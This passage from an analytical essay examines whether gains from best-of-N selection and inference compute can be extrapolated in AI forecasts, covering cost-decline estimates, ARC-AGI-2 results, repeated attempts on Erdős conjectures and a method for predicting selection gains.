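The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max Q_i]\le\frac{\log N+\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tQ}\right]}{t}$$

If the average on the right is finite for some t, the expected quality of the best proposal grows at most logarithmically with N. For a standard normal distribution, choosing the best t gives an upper bound of √(2 log N), which grows even more slowly.

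The exception is a distribution with such a heavy tail that the average is infinite for every t. Suppose the chance that a proposal's quality exceeds x falls as 1/x². The expected quality of the best of N then grows roughly as √N, so a hundred times as many proposals yield something about ten times as good. This might describe research ideas or designs, a few of which are worth far more than the rest. But the essay adds the demanding condition that the judge must recognise the exceptional proposals in advance. As we saw earlier, a reward model with heavy-tailed errors instead picks out proposals it has overrated.

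The exception also can't apply to benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%. The value of selection in dollars or discoveries could therefore grow rapidly while its effect on test scores levels off.

### Rising costs and falling prices

OpenAI presented the results of its first reasoning models on charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord points out that a straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress but means that each equal gain multiplies the compute required. He compares OpenAI's results with the curves from *Large Language Monkeys*, which came from repeated attempts, and observes that OpenAI's charts didn't contain enough information to show whether its models did better than this brute-force approach. He guessed that o1 did.

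Ord's example is o3, which OpenAI tested on the visual puzzles of the first ARC-AGI benchmark. Its most expensive setting used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest setting of o1, and cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. Ord estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of three each year and better hardware by a factor of 1.4, for a combined factor of about four. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes five years. He concluded that o3's score showed what would be affordable around 2030, and that treating it as three months of progress would lead to forecasts that were too high.

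A forecaster can accept this reasoning and still question the fourfold rate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

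Other estimates are much higher, and they change how long a developer would have to wait for the next ten points in the example above:

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Wait for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, for Forethought | 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI, low end | 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| Epoch AI, high end | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| Median of an earlier Epoch AI analysis | 50-fold | 1.2 years |
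| Ruiloba Portilla, median | 73-fold | 1.1 years |

The figures measure different things. The 50-fold median is for the price per token, which leaves out the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use, and Epoch AI itself now considers it poor evidence for this purpose. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running a whole set of benchmarks. His result is also unstable. A weighted average gave a 32,000-fold fall per year, but this dropped to 27-fold when he left out one performance threshold distorted by the very expensive o1.

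All of these rates may also be too high for practical work. Epoch AI acknowledges that smaller models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere. It also suggests that very small models may never have strong general abilities, in which case costs would fall more slowly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that a shortage of computing capacity could raise the price of frontier models, even as cheaper models keep improving.

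A more basic problem with using these rates to predict N is that they describe the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, whereas a forecast of the frontier follows the best model available. If each new frontier model costs as much per answer as the last one did at its release, a fixed budget buys the same number of samples every year, and N doesn't grow. Falling prices help people who stay with an older level of capability, but the cheap replacement is often a different model. It may repeat its mistakes more often than the original, so 10,000 of its samples might not produce the gain predicted from the original's curve.

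Selection can still produce continuing gains as prices fall, but only if developers spend the savings on more samples. They might instead spend them on longer reasoning or a larger model, or keep them.

### Larger tasks also cost more

Total spending per task can rise without any change in selection, because larger tasks use more compute. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that we should compare an AI system's cost with what a person would charge for the same task.

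Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and a model completes one-hour tasks for $10 each. Its successor completes ten-hour tasks for $100 each, which is still 10% of the human cost. Now suppose a developer instead uses selection to get the first model to complete two-hour tasks, and each task needs ten attempts at $20 each. The total is $200, the same as a person would charge. Improvements like the successor's could be repeated without making AI less competitive, but another selection gain like this one would make the system more expensive than a person.

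Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from repeatable gains, but he thinks some results, such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably depended on using much more compute relative to human cost. His curves are invented illustrations, so his argument helps identify what to measure but doesn't establish how much of the progress came from each source.

He also suggests that in fields where answers are easy to check, there may be a wide range in which eight times the compute doubles the length of task a system can handle. Each doubling of task length would then quadruple the AI's cost relative to a person's. A system that starts at 1% of the human cost could handle tasks ten times as long before it cost as much as a person. If the price of compute then fell tenfold, the system could handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as those at the same relative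 cost. Selection would provide continuing gains throughout that range, despite the poor returns.

### When training takes over the gain

Training can build the gains from selection into the next model's baseline, which supports the view that they are one-time gains. But selection often still improves on the new model's single answers. If a verifier accepts some of those better answers and the developer trains on them, the model after that may start from a higher level, and the cycle can repeat.

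Ord has described a loop in which a model uses extra inference compute to write high-quality training data for a successor of about the same size. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the preconditions for this loop are met, since inference is getting cheaper and developers are training smaller models on more data. His data can't show whether any company is running the loop successfully.

In this scenario, selection would contribute to progress every year, but its contribution would appear in S, the single-sample score. A forecaster who extrapolates single-sample scores has already included it, so adding a separate yearly gain for selection would count the same progress twice.

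### A short-lived lead on ARC-AGI-2

Results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, show why it matters how a score was produced. In February 2026, Johan Land's system, which had models judge the reasoning behind candidate answers, scored 72.9%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think beat that score within days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had done so by July.

This sequence of results shows that a lead from elaborate selection can be brief. It doesn't establish that better models make selection unnecessary, because Deep Think also reasons in parallel and its score may depend on a similar use of compute. To tell whether the gain from selection stays the same or shrinks in newer models, we would need each model's score with one ordinary sample and with the same selection procedure.

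### Repeated attempts at open problems

Proof checkers make mathematics the most favourable case for sampling. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

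The team then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets and different setups:

| | Benchmark run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per conjecture | 1 | mostly 2 to 5 |
| Budget per attempt | $300 | varied, often larger |
| Judge | Lean proof checker | Lean proof checker |
| Conjectures solved | 2 of 68 (3%) | 5 of 68 (7%) |
| Total cost | about $20,000 | over $220,000 |

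Spending eleven times as much thus produced three more solutions. The average cost per solution rose from about $10,000 to about $44,000, and the three extra ones cost roughly $67,000 each. That may still be cheap for an important mathematical result, but the gain is small for such a large increase in spending, even though the checker could recognise every valid proof.

Repetition helped on three of the five problems GPT-6 Astra solved. The model solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but problem 1 in only two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. If these rates are accurate, one attempt at each of the five problems would solve 3.2 of them on average. Repetition would then account for about two of the five solutions, and larger budgets for much of the rest. This division is rough because the attempts differed and there were very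 few per problem.

Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, and all 172 attempts failed. Three failures are weak evidence about a single problem, because even with a 50% success rate, three attempts in a row would all fail one time in eight. But 172 failures across the group make it unlikely that a few more attempts would have solved many of these conjectures.

Problem 1 also shows how much a score can depend on the spending limit. GPT-6 Astra disproved it during the benchmark run, but at a cost of $405. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so the team had measured spending at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. The team later applied the correct prices and excluded the solution for exceeding $300. With a limit of $405, the score would have been three instead of two.

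By late October 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI (2026). That count includes every solution, so it doesn't measure what repeated sampling of one model would have achieved. But it does show that five was a poor estimate of how many would soon be solvable.

Company announcements usually contain less information than this. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports OpenAI's estimate that the tokens in the successful solutions would cost roughly $2,000. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi objects that the price should also include failed attempts. If only one attempt in 20 had succeeded, and failures cost as much as successes, the total would be $40,000. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as a count of successes without a count of attempts.

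### What a forecaster should record

A score is useful for extrapolation only when reported with the budget, the number of attempts, the selection rule and the judge. The budget should include the judge's computation and the failed attempts. It is best to record tokens as well as dollars. The team could correct the mistake about GPT-6 Astra's prices only because it had the token counts.

The number of attempts has to include attempts that usually go unreported. The selection rule should make clear whether the score is coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, or the accuracy of one returned answer. A forecaster who treats coverage as the accuracy a user would get will overestimate current systems, and one who compares it with last year's single-sample score will infer progress that didn't happen.

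How answers are judged can matter as much as which model produces them. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. A programmer with good tests may have this feedback, but someone asking an open research question usually doesn't.

The team recommends comparing generations by testing models under the same protocol across a wide, shared range of budgets. Testing only at a small budget can miss a newer model's ability to use more tokens, and testing only at a large one can miss how models perform at budgets most users can afford. A curve for each generation shows forecasters whether the newer one is higher by a constant amount, steeper or slower to level off. Selection or other inference compute would be a growing source of progress only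 if the newer curve were steeper or slower to level off.

Measuring these curves for every model is expensive, so it would help to predict the gain from cheaper data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, tried this for best-of-64 on mathematics and programming questions. They used 56 combinations of model, training method and task, with models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The predictor works from four statistics of the sampled answers:

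- how much the share of the most common answer varies between questions
- the median entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are more spread out
- how much the answers vary in length
- how early the first correct answer appears

The predicted and measured gains had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. On a slightly smaller set, average entropy alone did almost as well as all four statistics together (0.889 versus 0.890). Single-sample accuracy was a poor predictor, with a correlation of −0.24.

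The gain varied widely. In an earlier version of the experiment with 32 combinations, the five the predictor ranked highest gained 18 points on average, compared with 9 for five chosen at random. A forecaster who measures the gain on one model and adds it to every other model's score could easily be wrong by a factor of two, even if selection gives each model a one-time gain.

The method still requires sampling 64 answers to each of 200 questions with known answers, and saves only the work of scoring them. The earlier version couldn't predict gains from majority voting, and when Zhang and Li trained it without programming tasks and then tested it on them, the correlation was −0.56. The method also ranks existing models and does not forecast future ones. Using it to extrapolate from small open models to frontier systems, or from one kind of task to another, would require measuring at least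 some of the gains directly.
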